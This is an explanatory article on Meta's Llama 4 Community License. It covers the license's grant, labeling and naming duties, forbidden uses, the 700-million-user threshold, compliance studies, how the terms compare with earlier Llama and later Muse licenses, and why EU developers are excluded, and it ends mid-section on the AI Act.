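# The Llama 4 Community License and Meta's own terms for open-weight models

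## What does the Llama 4 license allow, and what does it require?

The Llama 4 Community License Agreement is Meta's own contract for its Llama 4 language models. Meta published it on April 5, 2025, together with two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Most people and companies may use, change and share the models free of charge, even commercially, but they must follow rules on labeling, naming and conduct. The very largest companies get no rights without Meta's separate consent.

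A language model is a program that continues text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. A model has open weights if outsiders can download and run them, whatever its license. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta cannot see a Llama model's inputs or outputs once a developer has downloaded it, so much of Meta's remaining control comes from the license.

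Scout and Maverick are multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. They are also "mixture of experts" models, which divide part of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each piece of text. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists 109 billion parameters for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick, with 17 billion active at a time in each. Scout fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip if the user compresses the weights. Meta only previewed a third, much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta has since moved on to a line of models named Muse, but its *Llama 4* product page lists Scout and Maverick alongside the newer models and still offers a download.

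Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that, under default copyright, only the author may use, distribute or modify a work. A download therefore comes with a license, which is the author's standing permission, with conditions. The common software licenses MIT and Apache 2.0 permit almost anything, as long as anyone who passes the work on keeps the license text and copyright notices with it. Meta's conditions go much further. They also bind as a contract, which a person accepts by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the models.

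### The grant

The agreement covers the model weights, the code for running, training and fine-tuning the models, and the documentation, which Meta together calls the Llama Materials. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets licensees use, copy, distribute and modify these materials and create derivative works from them, such as a version fine-tuned for legal research.

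The right is worldwide and royalty-free, so Meta takes no fee or share of sales. It is non-exclusive, so Meta can grant the same right to others. It is also non-transferable, so a company cannot sell its license to another company, but anyone who receives the models from it can accept the agreement themselves. Section 1(a) does not limit the right to research or noncommercial work. However, a paragraph elsewhere denies the right to people and companies based in the European Union for multimodal models, which include Scout and Maverick.

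### Duties that come with distribution

Someone who runs Llama 4 privately has few duties beyond obeying the law and avoiding the uses Meta forbids. The other duties in section 1(b) apply when a licensee distributes the models, a derivative of them, or a product or service that contains either.

The distributor must provide a copy of the agreement, although Meta accepts a link instead, according to its FAQ. Every copy of the Llama Materials must also include a text file called "Notice", with a line that names the license and states Meta's copyright.

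The distributor must "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama" on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. The agreement doesn't define "prominently", but Meta's FAQ gives examples. A blog post announcing a new feature complies if the words appear in the title, the subtitle or the first few sentences. A four-page article that mentions Llama only on its last page or in a footnote does not comply. For an online library that offers Llama models for download, Meta mentions only the notice file in the FAQ. But the agreement is the document people sign, and as worded, it would require the library to display the label too, because the duty covers anyone who makes the Llama Materials available.

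If a licensee uses the Llama Materials, or any output from them, to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" an AI model, and then distributes that model or makes it available, the model's name must begin with "Llama". This rule doesn't apply to models that stay inside the company.

The naming rule also applies to models that contain no part of Llama. Suppose a developer has Llama write a million practice questions and trains an unrelated model on them. Meta discusses a similar case and concludes that the new model needs the name but not the label, because it was not built on Llama and may contain none of it. However, the license binds only those who accept it, and Meta's definition of the Llama Materials does not include outputs. On that wording, a developer who trains on Llama-written text found on the web, without ever using Llama itself, has not accepted the license. The rule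 could also conflict with other licenses. If another company required its own model's name to come first, nobody could train on the outputs of both models and satisfy both licenses.

Because "Llama" is a trademark, users need Meta's permission to comply with the license's naming rule. Section 5(a) grants that permission, requires users to follow Meta's brand guidelines, and assigns to Meta any goodwill from their use of the name.

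### Forbidden uses

Section 1(b)(iv) makes Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* part of the contract. The licensee promises not to use Llama 4 in the ways the policy forbids, and not to allow others to do so. Meta sorts the forbidden uses into five groups.

The longest group of prohibitions covers breaking the law or violating other people's rights. It includes terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking, harassment, unlicensed practice of law or medicine, malware, collecting private information without a legal right to it, and unlawful discrimination in jobs, credit or housing. It also bars licensees from intentionally circumventing or removing usage restrictions or "other safety measures", which is especially relevant to people who modify models.

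The next group of prohibited uses covers activities that risk death or bodily harm, including many lawful ones. It prohibits using Llama for military purposes, nuclear industries, espionage, weapons, illegal drugs, promoting self-harm or inciting violence. It also prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing a city's power grid. The company may not use Llama for that, regardless of any government certificates it holds, but it may use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid.

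The third group covers deception: fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews, impersonation, and passing off Llama's output as human work. Under the last two groups, a licensee must tell end users about any known dangers of its AI system, and must not connect Llama with third-party tools designed to produce unlawful content or claim that the output of such tools comes from Meta.

Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others who want to use Llama 4 in a way its acceptable use policy prohibits to contact it, and considers their requests case by case. Meta also keeps what it calls "the most recent copy" of the policy on a web page. The license agreement points to that page but has no clause on whether a later version binds someone who accepted an earlier one.

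### The 700-million threshold

Section 2 requires the largest companies to request a license from Meta, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". It applies if, on the Llama 4 version release date, the products and services of the licensee or its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users "in the preceding calendar month". Until Meta expressly grants the license, the company has no rights under the agreement and may not test the models, even internally.

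Llama 4 was released on April 5, 2025, the date also given on the model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. The test of 700 million monthly users therefore applies only to March 2025, the preceding calendar month. Summaries often get this wrong. TechTarget, for example, describes 700 million monthly users as a limit past which a company needs a commercial license, which implies that the count is ongoing.

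Section 2 applies its threshold only to a firm's user count in March 2025, so later changes in size don't affect whether the firm needs Meta's permission to use Llama 4. A firm that had 650 million users then and has 900 million today can keep using Llama 4 without asking Meta, and so could a startup founded in 2026 that grew to two billion. A company that had 720 million users in March 2025 still needs permission, even if it has since shrunk to 300 million. Growth can still leave a firm without access to other versions, because each comes with its own agreement. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, ties its test to the release date of Llama 3.2.

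Suppose a company whose messaging app had a billion users in March 2025 wants to put Llama 4 into a tool for 5,000 accountants. The tool's size is irrelevant because Section 2 counts the users of everything the licensee and its affiliates offer, whether or not Llama is in it. Meta says in its FAQ that the count includes customers of software applications and hardware devices. Setting up a subsidiary for the tool would not help, since the parent is an affiliate.

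A third company, also with a billion users, buys help-desk software from a supplier that built Llama 4 into it. Under section 1(b)(ii), section 2 does not apply to anyone who receives the materials from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product", so the company can use the software without its own license from Meta. This exception lifts only section 2, so the prohibitions on certain uses still apply. The agreement does not define "integrated end user product". The term surely covers finished office software and surely excludes a bare copy of the weights, but many cases in between are unclear.

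Neither the agreement nor the FAQ specifies whether someone who uses two of a firm's apps counts once or twice. If each app has 400 million users and 200 million people use both, the total could be 600 million or 800 million. The clause is also unclear about a small licensee that a much larger company buys after the release date, because it could refer to the licensee's affiliates in April 2025 or its current ones.

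### Ownership, lawsuits and the end of the license

Under section 5(b), as between a licensee and Meta, the licensee owns the derivative works and modifications it makes, and Meta still owns the Llama Materials. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes Scout owns its changes, but it can use or share the fine-tuned model only while it keeps its license to Scout.

A licensee can lose its license in two ways. First, the license ends automatically on the day the licensee files a lawsuit or counterclaim against "Meta or any entity" claiming that the Llama Materials or Llama 4's outputs infringe its intellectual property or other rights. A publisher that uses Llama 4 would have to stop using it if it sued Meta for training the model on its books, or sued another company over Llama's output. Suing Meta about something else, such as an unpaid bill, does not end the license.

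The second is breach. Under section 6, Meta may terminate the agreement if the licensee breaks any of its terms, and on paper even a missing label is enough. The agreement doesn't require Meta to give a warning or time to fix the breach. After termination, the licensee must delete the Llama Materials and stop using them.

Meta also supplies the models "as is", without warranties, and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damages. Licensees must indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use or distribution of the models. California law governs the agreement, and California courts have exclusive jurisdiction, even for licensees in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, whose contract is with Meta's Irish company.

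### Do model makers follow the label and naming rules?

Some well-known models follow the naming rule and others don't. The examples below descend from earlier Llama versions, so the earlier licenses govern them, but Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* and the Llama 3.3 license contain the same naming sentence, word for word.

The chipmaker NVIDIA complies with Meta's license terms. It derived Llama-3_3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1_5 from Llama 3.3 70B, so the Llama 3.3 license applies. The model's page (NVIDIA, 2025) links to Meta's license next to NVIDIA's own and includes the words "Built with Llama". A larger model listed there, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1, follows the same pattern, and its name points to the Llama 3.1 license. NVIDIA's page for a Llama 4 model, *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, also has the license link and the label.

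DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, named two of its Llama-based models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Unless it had a separate arrangement with Meta, these names break the rule because they don't begin with "Llama". The models belong to the R1-Distill series, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other companies' smaller models on 800,000 samples curated with its own model, R1. According to the model card reproduced in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, the 8-billion-parameter version comes from Llama 3.1 and the 70-billion-parameter version from Llama 3.3, each originally under the matching Llama license.

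The license tag is arguably the bigger problem. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, DeepSeek lists the 70B model as "mit". The model card acknowledges the Llama origin, but a developer who reads only the tag would not learn of Meta's conditions, including the 700-million threshold. NVIDIA hosts the smaller model, and its page, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, lists both the MIT and the Llama 3.1 licenses and adds "Built with Llama", but keeps the name DeepSeek chose.

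Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, discussed a "Built with Muse" label requirement similar to Llama's in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* in October 2026. Lambert (2026) recalled that Meta had tried this with Llama and wrote that "almost no one complies". He follows open models closely, but this is his impression and he gives no count.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a related question, whether projects keep a model's license terms when they reuse it. The study traced about 7,000 popular models into some 136,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a model had a machine-learning license, a type that often restricts how people may use the model, only 0.4 percent of projects kept a license of that type. Most switched to a permissive license such as MIT.

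The 99.6 percent figure is better evidence that developers pay little attention to model licenses than that they violate any particular clause. It covers the whole class of machine-learning licenses, so it is not the share of Llama users in breach, and the researchers did not look for Meta's label. Many of the projects may also contain no weights, only a line of code that fetches a model from Hugging Face, and it is debatable whether such a project "contains" the Llama Materials and so owes the label. A developer can also put an MIT license on their own code and still pass Meta's terms along with the model.

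The drift also appears between models, where missing weights are a weaker excuse. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the license tags of parent models and their derivatives across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. About 15 percent of the 320,065 parent-child pairs had different licenses. The changes were mostly from restrictive commercial licenses, including several of Meta's, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. The researchers suspect that the appeal of openness influences developers more than the threat of a lawsuit. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one license conflict in 52 percent of the software supply chains it examined. One recurring type was an Apache 2.0 component that depends on a Llama 2 model. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned,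 whose developers confirmed 11 and had fixed 8 by the time of writing.

None of these studies examines Llama 4 separately. Wang and colleagues ran their code search two months before its release, and Jewitt and colleagues stopped collecting models less than three weeks after it. Compliance is also poor under other licenses. In the 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8 percent of models labeled with MIT, Apache 2.0 or a similar permissive license lacked the full license text, even though including it is about the least a license can require.

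Enforcement appears limited. Meta has an email address for reports of unlicensed use, and other users occasionally raise the issue themselves. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Consider renaming the model*, one user quoted the Llama 3.3 naming clause to the model's maker. Lambert calls the newer Muse license, which has a similar labeling rule, "unproven in court" and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

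## How do the terms differ from Meta's earlier and later ones?

Nearly every clause in the Llama 4 license first appeared in an earlier Llama license. Meta introduced the 700-million threshold with Llama 2 in July 2023, the label and a naming rule with Llama 3 in April 2024, and the EU clause with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Llama 2's license forbids using the model's output to improve other language models, but the licenses from Llama 3.1 onward allow it if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Meta's terms for its Muse models vary much more. Meta kept the first model's weights private, released another model under the standard Apache 2.0 license, and wrote a new license with a revenue test for a third.

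| Model | Commercial use | Size threshold | Use of outputs to train other models | Label and naming | EU clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Feb. 2023) | No | None | Noncommercial only | None | No |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Yes | 700 million monthly users | Banned for other language models | None | No |
| Llama 3 (Apr. 2024) | Yes | 700 million monthly users | Banned for other language models | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; model names begin with "Llama 3" | No |
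| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Yes | 700 million monthly users | Allowed, with the naming rule | "Built with Llama"; model names begin with "Llama" | No |
| Llama 3.2 (Sept. 2024), 3.3 (Dec. 2024) and 4 (Apr. 2025) | Yes | 700 million monthly users | Allowed, with the naming rule | Same as Llama 3.1 | Yes, for multimodal models (3.3 has none) |
| Muse Glimmer (Aug. 2026) | Yes | None | Allowed | None | No |
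| Muse Spark Open (Oct. 2026) | Yes, but some companies need a separate agreement | $20 million in revenue; reports differ on the period and scope | Unclear, because the terms extend to outputs | "Built with Muse" or "Built with Muse Spark Open"; reports differ | None reported |

### The research license and the leak

Meta released the first LLaMA models in February 2023 for noncommercial research only. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and from then on anyone could download them.

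The leak gave people the files without any right to use them. A hobbyist could run a leaked copy at home with little risk, but a company that built a product on one would have had no license to show its customers or investors. Even approved researchers could not sell what they made. In March 2023, a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca and had to limit it to noncommercial research, partly because of LLaMA's license. The training examples also came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI barred customers from using its output to build competing models. Meta put a similar ban in its next license.

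### What Llama 2 opened up

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) allows commercial use, so a company could build a product on Llama 2 and charge for it without paying Meta. It also already had several other parts of the Llama 4 license, including the notice file, the link to an acceptable use policy, the exception for integrated end user products, and the clause that ends the license of anyone who sues over the model.

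Llama 2's license did not require developers to display a label or put "Llama" in a model's name, though Meta made the name compulsory nine months after Llama 2's release. The Llama 2 trademark clause let licensees use Meta's names only as needed for "reasonable and customary use in describing and redistributing" the materials. A developer who fine-tuned Llama 2 could say so in the documentation, but had no clear right to build a brand on the name.

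Section 1(b)(v) bars licensees from using the Llama Materials, or any output from them, to "improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives. A developer could therefore have Llama 2 write practice questions and train a second copy of Llama 2 on them, but could not use the same questions to train another company's model or one built from scratch. Read literally, the clause even bars using Llama 2 to improve Llama 3, which is not a derivative of Llama 2. A company would also break it by training a model on Llama 2's output for purely internal use. Because the clause covers the Llama Materials as well as their output, having Llama 2 pick the best documents for another model's training data would arguably break it too.

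### How the ban became a naming rule

The Llama 3 license kept the ban and added the label. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists both in its summary of the license, along with the 700-million threshold. The label then had a longer wording, "Built with Meta Llama 3".

Llama 3's license also had a naming rule. Anyone who used the Llama Materials to create or improve an AI model and then distributed it had to begin the model's name with "Llama 3". The rule did not mention outputs. In practice it applied mostly to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 itself, because the license banned using Llama 3 to improve other language models.

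For Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta deleted the ban and extended the naming rule to cover outputs. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the Llama 4 license repeat the new sentence. Meta also shortened the required name to "Llama", so developers no longer had to include a version number. It gave licensees permission to use the trademark so that they could comply.

The change mattered because of synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. Good human-written examples of worked math problems, for instance, are scarce and expensive. A strong model can write millions of them, and a smaller model trained on them gains some of the strong model's skill but costs much less to run. Llama 3.1 included a model with 405 billion parameters, by far the largest Llama at the time, which few developers could afford to run for everyday work. Training smaller models on its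 output was one of the best uses for it, and the Llama 3 terms would have allowed that only for models in the Llama family. The naming rule also exempts private models, which the ban did not.

Meta did not apply the change to its older models. Each version has its own agreement, so a person who accepted the Llama 2 license still may not use Llama 2's output to train unrelated language models. This can cause problems for developers who combine text from several sources. If half of a dataset came from Llama 3 and half from Llama 3.1, the developer can lawfully train an unrelated language model on only the Llama 3.1 half, and may no longer be able to tell the two apart.

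### What Llama 4 changed

The Llama 4 agreement differs very little from the Llama 3.2 agreement. Both have the same grant, label, naming rule, threshold, trademark permission and termination clauses. Meta updated the version name, the release date and the web addresses.

The same EU clause affected each release differently because it applies only to multimodal models. Llama 3.2 included two multimodal models, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and two small text-only models that developers in the European Union could still use. Llama 3.3 was text-only, so the clause excluded nobody from it. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so developers in the EU had no Llama 4 model they could use.

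The new release date also changed the month in which users are counted, from August 2024 to March 2025. A company that grew from 600 million users to 750 million between those months can use Llama 3.2 under the public license but must ask Meta for a license to use Llama 4. Meta kept the threshold at 700 million through all six releases from Llama 2 to Llama 4, although the number of people online grew and more companies came close to it.

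### Why 700 million users?

When Meta introduced the threshold in July 2023, it covered only a handful of companies. Google, Apple and Microsoft were well above it, as were TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Tencent, whose app WeChat had about 1.3 billion users. Snap was only slightly above it, having reported 750 million monthly users for Snapchat that February. Several of these companies compete with Meta for users and advertising, and the threshold stopped them from using Meta's research for free.

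The 700-million-user limit did not stop AI companies such as OpenAI, which had far fewer users than that in June 2023, the month that counted for Llama 2, and could have accepted the license. The ban on using Llama 2 to improve other language models kept OpenAI from using it in training. The two clauses thus covered different kinds of rival, and after Meta dropped the ban in 2024, only rivals with huge consumer audiences still faced a barrier.

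Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason on the company's earnings call in July 2023. He argued that Meta should get part of the revenue if a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama through its cloud service. He did not expect this to bring in much money soon.

Evidence of such deals emerged in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which authors accuse Meta of training Llama on pirated books. *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (Adebayo, 2025) reports that a filing by the authors' lawyers revealed revenue-sharing agreements between Meta and companies that host Llama, which run the model on their own computers and charge customers for access. Meta receives a portion of what the hosts earn, according to News Minimalist's *Meta engages in revenue-sharing for Llama AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch's report. The filing does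 not identify the hosts that pay, but Meta's hosting partners included Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and Google Cloud.

Zuckerberg's statement in July 2024 that selling access to Llama was not Meta's business model is fairly easy to reconcile with the filing, although News Minimalist contrasts the two. A company can take a share of its partners' sales without making that its main business, and Zuckerberg had announced the plan to do so a year before.

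The filing is consistent with the idea that Meta set the threshold to make large hosts negotiate. A host below the threshold doesn't have to pay Meta, but one above it needs Meta's consent, which Meta can charge for. The filing doesn't prove that this was the purpose, because smaller hosts might also have chosen to pay for something the public license doesn't offer, such as early access to new models or engineering help.

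The threshold is a crude way to collect revenue from hosts, though. It excludes large companies that would never resell Llama, and it lets a specialized hosting company with few users sell access to Llama without paying.

### From closed weights to Apache 2.0

In August 2025, after Llama 4, Meta again wrote noncommercial terms, this time for a research model about computer code. Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025) is titled "FAIR Noncommercial Research License", after Meta's research lab FAIR, and has its own acceptable use policy.

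Meta released Muse Spark, the first of the Muse models, in April 2026 without public weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as available on Meta's website and in its AI app, with a private preview for selected developers. Because users send their requests to Meta's computers, Meta can see the requests, refuse them, or cut off access. It therefore has far less need for a license that regulates copies on other people's machines.

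Four months later Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. Hugging Face (2026) describes it as a distilled version of Muse, meaning Meta trained it to imitate the larger model, and recommends it for people who want to run an AI agent on their own computer. Apache 2.0 has no user threshold, doesn't require products to carry a label, and doesn't list forbidden uses or exclude Europe. It also lets developers train other models on Glimmer's output and name them as they please.

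Apache 2.0 has a milder lawsuit clause than the Llama 4 license. Someone who sues over Llama 4 and claims that it infringes their copyright loses the whole license. Under Apache 2.0, only a patent suit over the work triggers the clause, and the person who sues loses only the patent part of the license.

Amanda Brock, who heads the British open technology group OpenUK, called Glimmer "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective" (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). She added that the model was still not fully open source because Meta had not released the training data, code and other components.

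### The Muse Model License

On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, and went back to custom terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. The announcement mentions the Muse Model License in one sentence and refers to "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, but it gives no threshold.

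Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, and Lambert both report that products built on the model must carry a label, that an acceptable use policy applies, and that companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement. Riley gives the label as "Built with Muse Spark Open" and Lambert as "Built with Muse". Riley also reports that the license prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses, as the Llama 4 policy does. Neither mentions a naming rule or an EU clause, although Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and video.

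The treatment of outputs could matter most to developers. Lambert reads the license as applying all of these terms to the model's outputs and derivatives, and concludes that it is legally unclear whether developers can safely use Muse Spark Open for synthetic data. Llama 4's naming rule applies to an unrelated model trained on its outputs, but the 700-million threshold does not. If Lambert's reading is right, a small model trained on text from Muse Spark Open might need the label, come under the use policy and count toward the revenue test. Developers would also want to know whether this holds when only one percent of the training text came from Muse. Meta's new terms are looser than Llama 2's outright ban, but on this reading they are stricter than any it has applied to outputs since Llama 3.1.

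Meta has not explained why Glimmer and Muse Spark Open have such different terms. The most likely reason is that people will run them in different places. Glimmer is small enough for a personal computer, so there is little hosting revenue to share. Muse Spark Open can run at home too, but Meta's demonstration used two high-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory in total, so most people will rent access from a host.

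Lambert thinks that if anything holds the model back, it will be the license. He also observes that licenses have not determined which AI models people adopt so far, which fits the widespread disregard for license terms found in the studies of Hugging Face and GitHub. But he worries about the future, because he considers complex, nonstandard terms an unnecessary risk while Meta is trying to win back developers.

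### How the revenue test works

Riley and Lambert disagree about the threshold. According to Riley, only companies that charge customers for hosted access to the model need an agreement, and only once they have grossed more than $20 million within 12 months. Riley also reports that developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay no fee. Lambert puts the figure at $20 million a month across the entire business of a company that deploys the model, which comes to $240 million a year.

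Neither Lambert nor Riley quotes the clause, and only the license text can show who is right. They clearly disagree about the period, since one figure is twelve times the other. They may disagree less about scope than it seems. Lambert explains that AI companies write such clauses to get a share of the revenue when others resell access to their models, which is what Riley describes. Both could be right about scope if Meta counts a company's total revenue but asks only hosts to sign.

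Lambert's figure also resembles a term in the license for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a mailing-list post by Stef, quotes the license, which requires a "Kimi K2" label on any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Meta may have borrowed the number, or Lambert may have had Kimi's clause in mind.

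The difference would matter a great deal to some companies. A host that earns $60 million a year, or $5 million a month, by renting out Muse Spark Open and other models would need an agreement with Meta according to Riley, but not according to Lambert. A supermarket chain with revenue of $500 million a month that builds the model into its shopping app wouldn't need one according to Riley, but would need a license if Lambert's description is literally correct. If the chain used the model only for its own staff, it wouldn't need a license under either account, because Lambert notes that the license permits internal research and applications.

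On either account, a company can become subject to the revenue test as it grows, which cannot happen with Llama 4's one-time count of users. A startup with $2 million in annual revenue may begin hosting Muse Spark Open without Meta's agreement, then need that agreement to continue after a few years of growth. Its customers would already depend on the service by then, which would put Meta in a strong negotiating position. But revenue is easier to check than monthly users, because companies already count it for accounting and taxes.

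If Riley's account is right, the test also applies to different companies. Snap could put Muse Spark Open in Snapchat without asking Meta, which its user count has kept it from doing with Llama 2. Specialized hosts, which the Llama threshold did not affect, would now need an agreement once their revenue passed $20 million. Requiring agreements from hosts is much closer to the reason Zuckerberg gave in 2023 than counting users was. Meta lists Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and OpenRouter as its "hosted inference partners" for the model but does not disclose what, if anything, they pay.

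## Why are developers in the European Union left out?

A paragraph at the end of Meta's Acceptable Use Policy withholds Scout and Maverick from developers in the European Union. Meta announced the exclusion in July 2024, nine months before it released Llama 4, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. At the time, Meta was in a dispute with privacy regulators over training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. That dispute explains the timing better than the EU's AI Act does. But neither privacy law nor the AI Act explains how Meta worded the clause, and Meta kept the clause after it went ahead with the training.

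### What the clause withholds

For "any multimodal models included in Llama 4", Meta does not grant the rights in section 1(a) of the license agreement to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. This exclusion appears in Meta's policy, below the list of forbidden uses. The license agreement itself grants worldwide rights and does not mention the exclusion.

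Without those rights, a developer has no permission to use the models. A licensee who generates spam with Llama 4 breaks an agreement with Meta, whereas a developer in Lyon who downloads Scout never had a license and would need some other legal basis for copying the weights. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, so the strength of any claim by Meta is uncertain.

The license looks at where a person is domiciled or where a company has its principal place of business, regardless of nationality or place of registration. A domicile is roughly a permanent home, so a French engineer who has settled in Montreal may use Scout. A company's principal place of business is usually where its top managers run it, so a start-up with its managers in Paris has no rights to Scout under the license, even if it is registered in Delaware.

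Whether the clause applies depends on the type of model, not on how it is used. The Lyon developer may not use Scout even for plain text, but may use Llama 3.3, which cannot process images. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the user ptrdvn quoted the same clause from the Llama 3.3 policy and asked whether it applied. Meta's staff replied that it covers only multimodal models. Llama 4 has no text-only version, so a European developer who wanted to keep using Llama had to stay with the 2024 models.

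### Who in Europe can use Llama 4?

The clause exempts "end users of a product or service" that incorporates the models. For example, a Spanish office worker can use an American writing assistant that runs on Maverick.

Meta's FAQ covers four situations involving companies outside the EU. Such a company may sell products containing the models to customers in the EU. It may also have developers in its EU office work with the models. An EU resident employed directly by a non-EU company may use the models for that job, but not for a private project. A non-EU company keeps its rights even if it is a subsidiary of an EU company, but its EU affiliates may not take part in the development or distribution.

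Under the last answer, many multinationals could breach the license without realizing it. American companies often employ their French staff through a French subsidiary, which is a separate company with its principal place of business in France. An engineer in Paris may fine-tune Scout if the parent company employs her directly, but apparently not if the subsidiary does, even if her work and office are the same.

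A Paris start-up without a foreign parent cannot download Scout, fine-tune it or build it into a product. It could set up an American subsidiary, but that company would need its own principal place of business outside the EU, and the Paris team would have to stay out of the work. An American competitor can build on Llama 4 and sell the result in Paris. When Meta announced its plan, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the plan might also prevent non-EU companies from offering such products in Europe. The final clause allows them to, which puts European developers at a disadvantage in their own market.

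The terms are less clear about companies that rent access to a model. Suppose an EU start-up builds a translation app and pays an American host to run Maverick for it, without ever downloading the weights. The start-up is the host's customer, but the people who use the app are the final users, and neither the policy nor the FAQ defines "end user". The start-up would be safer to assume that it has no rights under the license, since building a product with the model is what a developer does.

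It is unclear whether the clause covers European universities, because it names only individuals and companies. A public university is not ordinarily considered a company, so on a literal reading it has the same rights as a university in Ohio. Its researchers could then use the models for their jobs, by analogy with the FAQ's answer about employees. Students have no such job and would fall under the ban on individuals. However, a court might read "company" broadly enough to include any organization, so a cautious university would ask Meta first.

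### The dispute over Europeans' posts

In a statement to Axios, Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios, Meta's problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act.

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train future models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It told Axios that it had sent more than two billion notifications to users in the EU, with a way to opt out, and had briefed regulators months before. According to Euronews (2024), the plan also covered non-public data, except for chats between individuals. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in Europe, told the company to postpone the training. Meta also paused the European launch of its AI assistant.

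A Meta representative told Axios that models need European data to reflect the region's terminology and culture, and Meta complained that Google and OpenAI were already using such data. According to Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that companies are responsible for complying with EU law.

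The privacy dispute is a stronger reason for Meta to delay its own assistant in Europe than to stop a German company from downloading a finished model. If the model knows too little about Germany, the company can judge that for itself and fine-tune the model on German material. The GDPR protects written posts as well as photographs, yet Meta promised in the same statement to Axios that Europeans would get its next large text-only model. Photographs may have worried Meta more, since an American's holiday picture can show a European who never agreed to its use, but this is a guess, and Meta's statement does not mention it.

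The clause also doesn't cover the same countries as the GDPR. The GDPR applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU, but the clause leaves developers there free to use Llama 4. Britain has a nearly identical law, and Meta planned to release the models there. Meta explained the difference by saying that EU regulators take much longer to interpret existing law. If so, the problem was more the regulators' pace than the rules, and withholding the models was one way to pressure the regulators. European companies that lost access would probably complain to their governments. Axios saw the decision as setting up a showdown, but this doesn't prove that Meta's purpose was to apply pressure.

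The training dispute eased soon after Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. On April 14, Meta announced that it would train on public posts by adults in the EU and on their conversations with its AI assistant, and offered them a form to object. A German consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused in a preliminary ruling on May 23, and Meta began the training a few days later.

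The clause did not change. Meta's FAQ still describes the restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, and the page is recent enough that its menu includes Muse Glimmer, a model from August 2026. Meta may have kept the clause partly out of inertia, since it had moved on to other models by then and rarely rewrites the terms of old ones. Still, if the dispute over Europeans' posts was the only reason for the clause, Meta had little reason to keep it for more than a year after it began training on those posts.

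### Was the AI Act the reason?

Some reports blamed the exclusion on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) suggests that the Act's transparency and compliance requirements motivated Meta, but cites no statement from the company.

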